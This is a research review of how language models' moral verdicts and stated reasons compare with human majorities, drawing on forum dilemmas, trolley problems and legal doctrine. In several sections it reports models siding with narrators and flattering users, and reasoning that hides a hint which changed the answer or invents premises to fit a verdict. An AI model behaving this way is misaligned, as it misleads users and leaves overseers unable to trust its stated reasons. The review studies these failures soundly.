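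| Value | Share of people's mentions | Share of models' mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| Compassion | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Respect | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Care | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Well-being | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Each group's own top ten | 35.2% | 81.6% |

The models were roughly right about which values are common but greatly exaggerated how common they are. They especially underrepresented less common values, such as inclusivity and convenience.

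Part of the difference may arise because the prompts asked for the verdict before the rationale, so the values had to fit a verdict the model had already given. A model that nearly always clears the narrator has few chances to mention the values that people cite when they condemn someone. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the values the models cited were also less varied on dilemmas where almost everyone agreed.

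The most common values also shouldn't be called "majority reasons", since even autonomy accounts for only 5.5% of the values people mention. Someone who doesn't mention autonomy may still care about it, just as a judge who rejects one premise may say nothing about the others.

### Restoring the spread of reasons

Russo and colleagues then tried to make the models' answers more varied with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It has four steps:

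1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's rationales.
2. Estimate separate frequencies for each topic, allowing them to differ somewhat from the overall ones.
3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles as there are human judgments, using the frequencies for its topic. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Give the model one profile at a time and tell it to judge the dilemma entirely by those values.

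With the profiles, the models' verdicts moved much closer to people's, even though the profiles contain no verdicts and a model could have kept its usual verdict and justified it with the new values. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the council to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The models' reasons also became more like people's in their variety, as the share of mentions that went to the ten values the models usually mention most fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

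The 5-point figure is hard to take at face value. If people split evenly on a dilemma and a model gave 32 verdicts with exactly the right probabilities, its share of "acceptable" verdicts would still be off by about 7 points on average, by chance. Averaging several runs before comparing them with people would explain the lower figure, and Russo and colleagues did repeat some of their experiments ten times. The gap on 300 new dilemmas, which were not used to compile the list of values, is a better guide. It fell from 24 points to 11.

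Two results suggest that a varied set of instructions isn't enough by itself to spread out a model's verdicts. When Russo and colleagues drew profiles in the same way from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, the gap didn't shrink. The gap also depended on a setting called α, which keeps each topic's value frequencies closer to the overall ones as it increases. The gap was 18 points with α at 1, 8 points at 10 and 14 points at 50, so some value frequencies work better than others. A more direct check would be to draw the same 60 values with equal frequency, which would keep the variety but remove the information about people.

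Even a perfect result would not test the discursive dilemma. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that the premise-based procedure works only for questions that divide into premises and conclusions, and values don't divide this way. In one of the dilemmas, a parent can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but declines. One commenter condemns the parent because family comes first, and another clears the parent because of a greater obligation to the children. Both appeal to family, so knowing that most people cite family doesn't tell us whether the parent acted wrongly. In the promise case, by contrast, p and q together settle the verdict.

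The method's success with values also doesn't mean it will work with premises. It draws values from the frequencies for a whole topic, so a profile may combine values that no single commenter would combine. With premises, this can distort the verdict. In Profile A, drawing judgments on p and q separately produces a verdict against the woman 49% of the time, although only 40% of people condemn her. Reproducing people's verdicts would require drawing each person's judgments on p and q together.

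### Verdicts and moral themes in seven models

In an earlier comparison with more dilemmas, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave the original text of 10,826 posts from the same forum to seven models, now several generations old. The models could also answer that everyone was at fault, that no one was, or that they needed more information. The table shows how often each model blamed only the other party or only the narrator.

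| | Only the other party at fault | Only the narrator at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% |

All seven models had learned from large amounts of internet text, but Llama 2 blamed the narrator in most cases and PaLM 2 almost never did. The majority opinion in the training text can't easily explain differences this large, unless the companies used very different texts. Post-training and how a model interprets the instructions seem more likely causes. For instance, Mistral tended to question whether "asshole" was a fair description of anybody, while people on the forum use the word simply to assign fault.

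GPT-4's verdicts condemned people about as often as Reddit's did, but the two often differed on particular cases. GPT-4's agreement with Reddit was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its agreement with itself on repeated runs was 0.85, so randomness explains little of the disagreement with Reddit.

The seven models did better as a group. When more of them gave a particular verdict of blame or innocence, a larger share of commenters gave it too. This is consistent with the small advantage of Russo and colleagues' council. If each model has its own bias, there will be more disagreement among different models than among repeated answers from one of them.

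The Reddit verdict in this comparison is the one in the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes), not a plain majority verdict. Users vote on a whole comment, so a comment may score highest because of its reasons, its verdict or its jokes. The same ambiguity arises when raters choose between two complete answers in post-training.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also trained classifiers to detect six moral themes in the explanations: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, social norms and obligations within relationships. GPT-4 cleared the narrator 15% more often when its explanation involved fairness, and Claude Haiku cleared the narrator nearly 30% less often when its explanation involved feelings. Reddit comments had the same tendencies. But honesty and obligations within relationships, the two themes closest to a broken promise, made little difference to most models' verdicts.

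These associations don't show that the models reached their verdicts through the themes. The themes of the posts had similar but weaker associations with the verdicts, so the narrator may simply be in the right more often in stories about fairness. Like a value, a theme also doesn't specify a premise, because an explanation that involves honesty might accuse the narrator of lying or praise her for telling the truth.

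### Siding with the narrator

A model may also depart from the crowd because it favours whoever is telling the story. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 2,000 posts in which the top comment condemned the narrator. On average, the models cleared the narrator in 42% of these cases, ranging from 18% to 65%. In one post, the narrator had left bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top comment pointed out that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the narrator's intention to clean up.

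A tendency to side with the narrator could easily be mistaken for verdict-based aggregation. When majority reasons and majority verdict conflict in the promise case, the majority verdict is always that the woman did not act wrongly. If she tells the story, a model that sides with narrators will say she did not act wrongly and so match the majority verdict, whatever people think about p and q. If her friend tells it and asks whether he was wrong to be angry, the same model may say she acted wrongly and so appear to follow the majority's reasons.

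Changing how the story is told can remove much of the bias. On the original posts, Russo and colleagues found that models matched commenters well when more than 90% supported the narrator (a KL divergence of 0.12, where zero means identical distributions), but much less well when more than 90% opposed the narrator (above 0.35). After the rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. Their main results come from the rewritten dilemmas, which largely avoid this problem, but people who ask a chatbot for advice usually tell their own side.

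Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, looked for the same bias in newer models. They took 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the narrator and paired each one with a version told by the other party. The models could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82% of pairs through the programming interface for developers, but in only 43% on the public website. ChatGPT-5.3 showed the opposite difference, clearing both narrators 24 percentage points more often on the website. Klem and Peters couldn't determine which features of the products caused these differences. Most researchers use the programming interface, so a chatbot could match people's majority verdicts in their tests and people's majority reasons in public use, or the reverse.

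Clearing both narrators can be consistent, because the models had only two answers to choose from and clearing both was the only way to find nobody at fault. The forum's own verdict was that the other party was at fault, but some commenters probably disagreed. The rates may therefore overstate the bias somewhat, though cases where nobody was at fault would have to be very common to account for 82% of the pairs.

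Cheng and colleagues' benchmark also scores replies for comforting the user, hedging and accepting the user's framing. These scores are a poor guide to verdicts. *FIGS* (2026) criticises them for counting warmth as sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the same scoring method marked 65% of human replies to condemned narrators as accepting the narrator's framing, so people can evidently accept much of a narrator's account and still think the narrator behaved badly.

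Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made small changes to 2,939 newer posts and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025. Adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator alone, so they don't simply agree with whatever the narrator claims. They were also 4.3 percentage points more likely to blame the narrator alone if the narrator reported that most people thought they had overreacted. A majority verdict mentioned in the prompt can therefore affect the answer too, although other people's opinions may be legitimate evidence about what happened.

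Changing the point of view had a larger effect than these additions. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models answered again. Retelling the story in the first or third person, without the forum's language, altered 24.3%. Verdicts were least stable when a model had originally blamed nobody or everybody. In the promise case, a rewording that left p and q untouched could therefore change which majority a model matched.

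The largest change came when van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models a story with no instructions. On a sample with equal numbers of each type of verdict, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict and an explanation, but in 9.2% when they wrote free-form advice instead. Another model had to infer the verdicts from the advice, but two people who checked 100 replies agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame. Some replies offered only sympathy and practical suggestions, with no verdict. A chatbot is therefore much less likely to blame someone who describes a broken promise without asking for a judgment than tests with explicit verdicts suggest.

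## Does asking for reasons first change a model's moral verdicts?

Asking for reasons first changes many of a model's moral verdicts, but no published experiment appears to show that it moves them towards the verdict the majority's reasons imply. On trolley problems, it makes models choose to save the larger group more often. On everyday conflicts, it changes nearly a quarter of verdicts, but moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changes just as many.

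Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to improve moral predictions with written reasoning. In *When to Make Exceptions*, they assembled cases in which it might be permissible to break a rule, and tested how well models could predict people's judgments about them. Their prompting method, MoralCoT, combined chain-of-thought reasoning with theories of moral reasoning from cognitive science. It beat seven existing models by 6.2% on the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Jin and colleagues concluded that a model might need to imitate human reasoning to capture how flexibly people apply rules.

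The promise case also depends on an exception, since a good enough excuse makes it permissible to break a promise. But whenever the majority's reasons and verdict conflict, a method that predicts the majority verdict more accurately moves away from premise-based aggregation. MoralCoT's reasoning also followed psychological theory, which may differ from the reasons most people would accept if asked.

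### The same trolley problems in two orders

Jin later took part in a much larger experiment that varied the order of reasons and verdicts. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of a trolley problem. In each version, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Each group has one to five people, and the groups can differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. In half of the versions, one group is larger than the other.

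One prompt told the models to think step by step and then decide, and the other told them to decide and then give their reasoning. Samway and colleagues collected five answers to each version at a temperature of 1. They then used another model to sort the stated reasons into 16 types:

- Eight are consequentialist, which means that they appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution to society.
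- Eight are deontological, which means that they appeal to duties, rights or fairness, such as treating everyone as equals or protecting the vulnerable.

The reason score in the table runs from −1, when all the reasons are deontological, to 1, when all are consequentialist.

| Groups differ in | Larger group saved, decision first | Larger group saved, reasons first | Reason score, decision first | Reason score, reasons first |
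|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 61.0% | 78.3% | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| Gender | 67.2% | 82.0% | −0.003 | −0.143 |
| Social status | 63.2% | 76.9% | 0.103 | −0.042 |
| Fitness | 64.8% | 79.5% | 0.243 | 0.028 |
| All versions | 64.1% | 79.2% | 0.230 | 0.052 |

When the models reasoned first, they saved the larger group 15 percentage points more often, yet their reasons became less consequentialist. This is puzzling, because saving as many lives as possible is the standard consequentialist choice.

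### Why the choices and the reasons moved in opposite directions

Part of the explanation is that the two measures cover different cases. The share of choices that save the larger group covers only the 320 versions with unequal groups. The reason score also includes the 320 versions with equal groups, where neither choice saves more lives. When they reasoned first, all the models gave more deontological reasons for equal groups than for unequal ones. Some of the change in reasons may therefore come from the equal-group versions, which don't affect the share of choices that save the larger group.

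How we classify reasons also matters, because either kind can support either choice. Suppose the car can save one doctor or five criminals, and a model gives the following answers.

| | Choice | Stated reasons | Larger group saved? | Reason score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision first | the doctor | a doctor will do more for society | no | 1 |
| Reasons first | the criminals | every life counts equally, and five lives are more than one | yes | −0.33 |

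The first answer counts as purely consequentialist although it saves fewer people. The second appeals first to equality, which is a deontological reason, and then to numbers, which is a consequentialist one. Samway and colleagues give a second reason half the weight of the first, so this answer scores (0.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or −0.33. A model that switched from the first answer to the second would save more people while giving less consequentialist reasons, which matches the pattern in the averages.

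Samway and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. They hypothesize that a model that decides first relies more on associations with particular kinds of people, such as doctors and criminals, and then constructs a consequentialist justification for its choice. The data on individual reasons fit this hypothesis fairly well. Models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often, while the overall reason score was almost uncorrelated with the choices (−0.17).

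But the models may just have given fewer arbitrary answers when they reasoned first. Some models tend to pick option A or option B regardless of which group it contains, and a model that always does so saves the larger group half the time. A model that saved the larger group whenever it took the case into account, and otherwise answered at random, would save the larger group 64.1% of the time if 72% of its answers were random, and 79.2% of the time if 42% were. The whole shift could in principle occur without any change in the model's moral outlook.

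Two results make this explanation plausible. Among models that reasoned first, those that gave the same answer after Samway and colleagues swapped the two options were more likely to save the larger group, with a correlation of 0.64. The improvement was also about as large in the gender versions as in the social status versions. If associations with kinds of people were the main cause, one might expect a larger effect when a model chooses between doctors and criminals than between men and women. Neither result is conclusive, and both explanations could be partly right.

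Samway and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so the step-by-step majority that condemns the woman in Profile A can't easily explain the shift. At that temperature, the ideal model would give each verdict just as often whether it gave its reasons or its verdict first. Since the verdicts did shift, at least one of the ideal model's assumptions must be false here. The models may have learned reasons and verdicts from different texts, or post-training may have sharpened their preferences at each step.

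The wording of the prompts could have contributed too. When Samway and colleagues asked for a decision followed by a "scratchpad", the models still overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first. The decision-first prompt therefore asks for "reasoning" instead, so the two prompts differ in wording as well as order.

### Reasons that go with the choices

Samway and colleagues also compared how often each model gave each type of reason with how often it saved the larger group. The correlations were generally much stronger when the reasons came before the decision. They take this as a sign that reasoning beforehand reveals more about how a model decides than an explanation afterwards, but acknowledge that the correlations can't establish causation.

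The correlations are across models, and the same link needn't hold within a single answer. A model could appeal to equality mostly when it chooses between men and women, and save the larger group mostly when it chooses between young and old. Arbitrary choices would also weaken the correlations in the decision-first condition, even if the explanations were sincere. Finding out whether a model's stated reasons determine its verdict requires a different kind of test.

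Even if the reasons did produce the choices, the shift wouldn't necessarily be a move to premise-based aggregation. Suppose that the verdict "the car should save the five criminals" depends on two premises:

- Every life counts equally.
- If every life counts equally, the car should save as many people as it can.

If most people accept each premise but would still save the doctor, a model that switches to the five criminals moves towards the majority's reasons and away from the majority verdict. If most people accept each premise and would save the criminals, it moves towards both. If most people reject the first premise and would save the doctor, it moves away from both. The trolley problems come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected over 40 million human judgments about whom a self-driving car should save. But those judgments are verdicts, so they don't show which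 premise a person who would save the doctor rejects.

### Models trained to reason

Many newer models write out their reasoning without being asked, because their developers trained them to deliberate before answering. Samway and colleagues compared six of these reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts. The ordinary models also reasoned before answering, so the study compares two ways of getting a model to reason.

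| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Larger group saved | Reason score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B | 77% → 93% | −0.09 → 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning off and on | 92% → 94% | −0.04 → 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off and on | 95% → 100% | −0.23 → −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and R1 Llama 8B | 58% → 87% | −0.08 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and R1 Llama 70B | 74% → 99% | −0.12 → −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 94% → 96% | 0.09 → 0.05 |

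The reasoning models saved the larger group more often in every pair, and in five of the six pairs they also gave more consequentialist reasons. Reasoning before a decision and training to reason are both associated with saving more people, but the first is associated with less consequentialist reasons and the second with more consequentialist ones, so the type of reason a model gives is evidently a poor guide to its verdict.

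The differences may partly reflect the temperature settings. Samway and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations and ran the reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 1 for the ordinary models. If a model has a 77% probability of choosing one of two options at a temperature of 1, applying a temperature of 0.6 directly to that choice raises the probability to 88%. The temperature also affects every word of the reasoning, so its total effect is hard to predict. The two Qwen 3 pairs are the cleanest comparison because each uses the same model with reasoning switched off and on, but both models already saved the larger group over 90% of the time with reasoning off.

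Other training can change a model's reasons a good deal without changing its choices much. Samway and colleagues tested 12 versions of Tülu, a 13-billion-parameter model, that its developers had trained with DPO on different preference datasets. The original version had a reason score of 0.17 and saved the larger group 57% of the time. After DPO, the reason scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, but the models still saved the larger group 55% to 66% of the time. All the versions reasoned before they decided. It would therefore be risky to infer a model's verdict in the promise case from the premises it usually affirms.

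### How many verdicts change anyway?

Any effect of asking for reasons first should be compared with the effect of changes that have no moral significance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made this comparison by giving four models 100 unaltered posts about everyday conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole and asking for a verdict followed by an explanation. They then repeated the test twice. The first repeat asked for the explanation before the verdict. The second kept the original order but moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put general instructions. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. Its last column gives the share of a larger set of posts on which a model's verdict varied across three identical runs.

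| | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.0% | 39.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.0% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.0% | 21.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 8.3% |

The share of verdicts that change when the explanation comes first is almost three times the chance rate in the last column, but that rate is probably too low for the 100 posts. It comes from all 2,939 posts, and on most of these the models blamed only the other party, which is their most stable verdict. The 100 posts contain equal numbers of four types of verdict, including the unstable ones that blame everybody or nobody, so identical runs on them would probably have disagreed more often.

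Moving the instructions is a fairer baseline because van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested it on the same 100 posts. Moving them changed as many verdicts overall as asking for the explanation first, and nearly twice as many in GPT-4.1. If a fifth of a model's verdicts changed when it reasoned first, we couldn't conclude from that number alone that the reasons caused the changes.

The models blamed exactly one party in 71.0% of cases when the verdict came first and 67.2% when the explanation came first, so writing the explanation first made the verdicts slightly less one-sided. Moving the instructions to the system message, an irrelevant change, made them more one-sided, at 78.8%. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models also exaggerated the majority opinion less when they reasoned first. In the trolley problems, however, reasoning made the choices more one-sided, so it doesn't seem to have a uniform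 effect on how strongly a model favours one answer.

The models were also more likely to blame the narrator alone when the verdict came first. In a case like the promise case, where guilt requires every premise, reasoning first should only turn a greedy "no" into "yes". The drop in sole blame doesn't refute this prediction, though it looks like a change in the opposite direction. A verdict that everyone is at fault also condemns the narrator, and in many of the posts a single wrong may be enough for guilt. Nobody knows in how many of these posts the majority's reasons and verdict conflict, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled at a temperature of 0.4 rather than greedily.

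Training models to reason doesn't seem to make their verdicts much more stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on a larger sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, and 19.4% of their verdicts changed. The rates ranged from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B.

They also examined whether the models checked their conclusions, for instance by considering another interpretation of the story. When the models did so under all three prompts, the verdicts agreed across the prompts in 38% of cases, compared with 76% when they never did. If one model checked its conclusion about a story, the others usually did too. This suggests that ambiguous stories prompt more checking and also produce less stable verdicts, so the checking itself probably didn't cause the instability. Cases in which the majority's reasons conflict with its verdict may well be ambiguous too, and a single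 answer would then be weak evidence of which majority a model matches.

### When the law supplies the premises

Models in the experiments above could choose which reasons to discuss. Legal doctrine restricts that choice by specifying which questions a court must answer and how the answers determine the outcome. In outline, the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation of freedom of assembly when:

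violation = protected assembly AND state interference AND NOT (basis in law AND legitimate aim AND necessity)

This is a fixed list of premises with a linking rule, much like the one in the promise case. The state can defend its interference only by meeting all three conditions in the brackets. Unlike most moral arguments, doctrine largely settles which premises matter. It doesn't settle whether they are true, and whether a restriction is "necessary in a democratic society" can be as contentious as any moral question.

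Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse's *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (2026) tested whether doctrine of this kind guides language models. Seven model configurations, including GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort, received short summaries of 13 freedom-of-assembly cases. Each model had to decide each case as the Court would and justify its decision. In one condition, the models also received an account of the doctrine with 16 questions to consider, such as whether the law was accessible and whether the restriction protected public safety. Four further conditions added material from the Court's guide to its case law.

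| Added to the case summary | Conclusions that matched the Court's |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| The doctrine and its 16 questions | 75% |
| Relevant passages from the guide | 80% |
| A map of the doctrine with related precedents | 87% |
| Both the passages and the map | 90% |
| Both, combined into an outline for the case | 96% |

The list of questions alone had no statistically significant effect. Accuracy rose from 69% to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 77% to 62% for GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. Each change amounts to about two of only 13 cases.

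The experiment doesn't test the effect of giving reasons first, because every prompt asked for the conclusion before the legal reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore gave a verdict before answering any of the 16 questions. The other five configurations could reason privately before they replied. With the list, their accuracy rose by an average of four percentage points, while the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude fell by four. One would expect this if a list of premises helps only when a model can work through it before giving a verdict, but the difference is about one case and could easily be chance.

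Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine has a strong guiding effect, which grows as the doctrine is represented more elaborately. But the larger gains may come as much from information as from structure. The guide dates from 2025, and all 13 decisions came after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended in 2023, so the guide may discuss some of the decisions the models had to predict. In the most successful condition, GPT-5 also prepared the outline for every model, so weaker models had help from a stronger one. GPT-5 was instructed not to assess the case, but it chose which questions were decisive.

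A court that follows such a doctrine can still face the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges agree that the police interfered with a protected assembly for a legitimate aim but disagree about the other two conditions.

| | Basis in law? | Necessary? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | no | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | yes |
| Third judge | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

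A court that votes on the outcome finds a violation by two to one. A model that answered each question in order, as the majority did, would find that the police had acted lawfully and out of necessity, and so conclude that there was no violation. That conclusion would count as an error when compared with the court's decision, even though a majority of the judges supported each premise.

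## Do the reasons a model states determine its verdict?

The reasons a model states sometimes determine its verdict, mainly on questions it can't answer without reasoning. On easier questions, researchers can often predict a model's answer from its internal activity before it has written any reasoning. Nobody seems to have established whether models need reasoning to decide divisive moral cases, and Samway and colleagues' correlations between reasons and choices are not enough to determine this.

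The reasons in a chain of thought may not determine the model's verdict. Suppose a model writes that a woman made a binding promise but had an adequate excuse for breaking it, so she did not act wrongly. The model may have got "not wrong" straight from the question, as it would in a direct answer, and then written an excuse to fit. Its answer would then be verdict-based, even though the chain looks premise-based. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from the question to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it produces the answer.

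### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known test of faithfulness, which Turpin and colleagues made prominent in 2023, adds a misleading hint to a question. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use this version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A".
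3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues found that models could switch answers because of a hint and give convincing reasons that didn't mention it. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that when these models used the hint, they disclosed it less than 20% of the time.

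Mirtaheri and Belkin studied three models of four to eight billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. They excluded cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything predicted the switch about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all the reasoning. The models switched least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions, which moral questions probably resemble more closely.

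In the promise case, the hint could be that most people think the woman did nothing wrong. A model that switched to "not wrong" and cited her excuse would be following the majority verdict while appearing to reason from premises. But the hint could also change the verdict through the reasoning, by making the model more likely to write that she had an excuse. The test shows that the reasoning omits something that affected the answer, but the stated reasons may have affected it too.

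### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short and added mistakes to them, and found that larger models sometimes gave answers that didn't depend on their reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. The model could follow the altered step to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or continue without using it or mentioning it. The table shows how often the model ended with a wrong answer.

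| | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the altered step had a larger effect on tasks that were harder for them. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from a model trained to reason, was much less likely to follow the error. The hard-reasoning figures are probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a small random sample of Gemma's answers to these questions, human annotators found errors in 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The human figure was still higher than the error rates on the other tasks.

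When an alteration contradicted a factual premise, Gemma gave a wrong answer in 8.5% of cases on general knowledge and 32.4% on hard reasoning. But ignoring a false premise is often right. If someone bought three apples in the problem but seven in the reasoning, a good model uses the number in the problem. A model can't check in the same way whether "sure, I'll be there" is a binding promise, since people who have read the same story disagree. A reversed moral premise might therefore have more influence than a reversed fact, but Jia and Mu report no results for moral questions.

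Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, made a larger change by giving 12 reasoning models a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer, as if it were the start of the model's own reasoning. An output counted as faithful only if the inserted argument changed the model's reasoning or answer and the model explained any mismatch between the two. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they changed position without explanation. The failures were most common in mathematics and code and less common in legal decisions and reviews of scientific papers, where there is more room for argument. This is mildly encouraging for moral reasoning. The standard is strict, though, because a model that immediately explains the flaw and keeps its original position counts as unfaithful.

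### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's answer is present before it starts to reason. They gave five models, with up to nine billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question, one of which was about whether someone's behaviour was socially acceptable. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activity just before the first word of reasoning. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range across the models.

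| Question | Probe score | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the behaviour acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 points |
| Is there an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 points |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 points |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 points |

On questions about behaviour, the probes were almost perfect and reasoning hardly changed the models' accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

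A predictable answer can still change, however. The questions about behaviour had labelled right answers, which the models gave 79% to 90% of the time without reasoning. If the behaviour is obviously rude, a probe can predict the verdict whether or not the model relies on its reasons. The probes were also nearly perfect on the anachronism questions, yet every model changed more than half of its answers when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version.

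Cox and colleagues also pushed a model's internal activity, while it wrote its reasoning and answer, in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and did so more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. Sometimes the model invented a premise to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and sometimes it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In the promise case, a reader would notice if a model affirmed both premises and then cleared the woman, but an invented excuse would look like ordinary reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how often models do this without interference. The push also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have affected the answer directly.

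Larger models show a similar contrast between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answer throughout the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general knowledge questions, the probes predicted the answer well from the start, long before another model could infer it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on the general knowledge questions but only 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

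A common reply to the evidence of unfaithfulness is that models mostly ignore their reasoning when they don't need it, and these results support it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier works for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. But this is little reassurance in the promise case, because a model can easily give a verdict on a short story without reasoning. It may need to reason if it learned about promises and excuses from separate texts, since Balesni and colleagues' models mostly failed to combine invented facts from separate texts when answering directly. Boppana and colleagues also found that larger models' answers to the same questions were predictable earlier, so models may need their reasons on fewer questions as they improve.

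### Premises supplied by a user

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on moral premises, which varied what a user told the model. The experiment simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each conversation was about one of 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half about the conduct of AI agents. A scripted user asked whether to do something and gave one reason for it and one against. Another model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

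In some conversations, the user added something later. Irrelevant additions, such as a request to talk about the weather, had no effect on the advice. Relevant additions shifted the score by up to 0.66 on average in the everyday dilemmas. For example, after one model advised a user to expose a resort's unethical practices, the user replied that they had no wifi and were leaving in two hours. Claude changed its advice least. On the dilemmas about AI agents, new reasons in favour of acting moved its score by only 0.15.

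The advice therefore depends on relevant premises, but the test was fairly easy. The weather is an obvious distraction, and a separate model wrote each relevant addition to oppose the advice given so far. Many additions also changed the facts of the case, whereas Ann, Ben and Cara disagree about how to judge the same facts.

Reversing the order of the two original reasons switched the advice between for and against in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The later reason tended to carry more weight, but this effect was statistically significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. Tennant and colleagues didn't repeat identical conversations to see how often the advice would have changed anyway, so some of the switches may be noise, but noise can't explain the consistent advantage of the later reason. This advantage also differs from the effect of order in Profile C, which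 arises from how authors' views on the two premises are related.

In some conversations, the user began by giving an opinion. This moved the Gemini and GPT models' scores towards that opinion by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, and by as much as 1.5 in individual cases, but had no significant effect on Claude. The models were also more likely to offer justifications for what the user wanted to do, especially in the reply right after the opinion. Tennant and colleagues call this "moral deliberative sycophancy", because the reasons change along with the verdict. It would be hard to detect from a single conversation, since the advice might still follow from the reasons.

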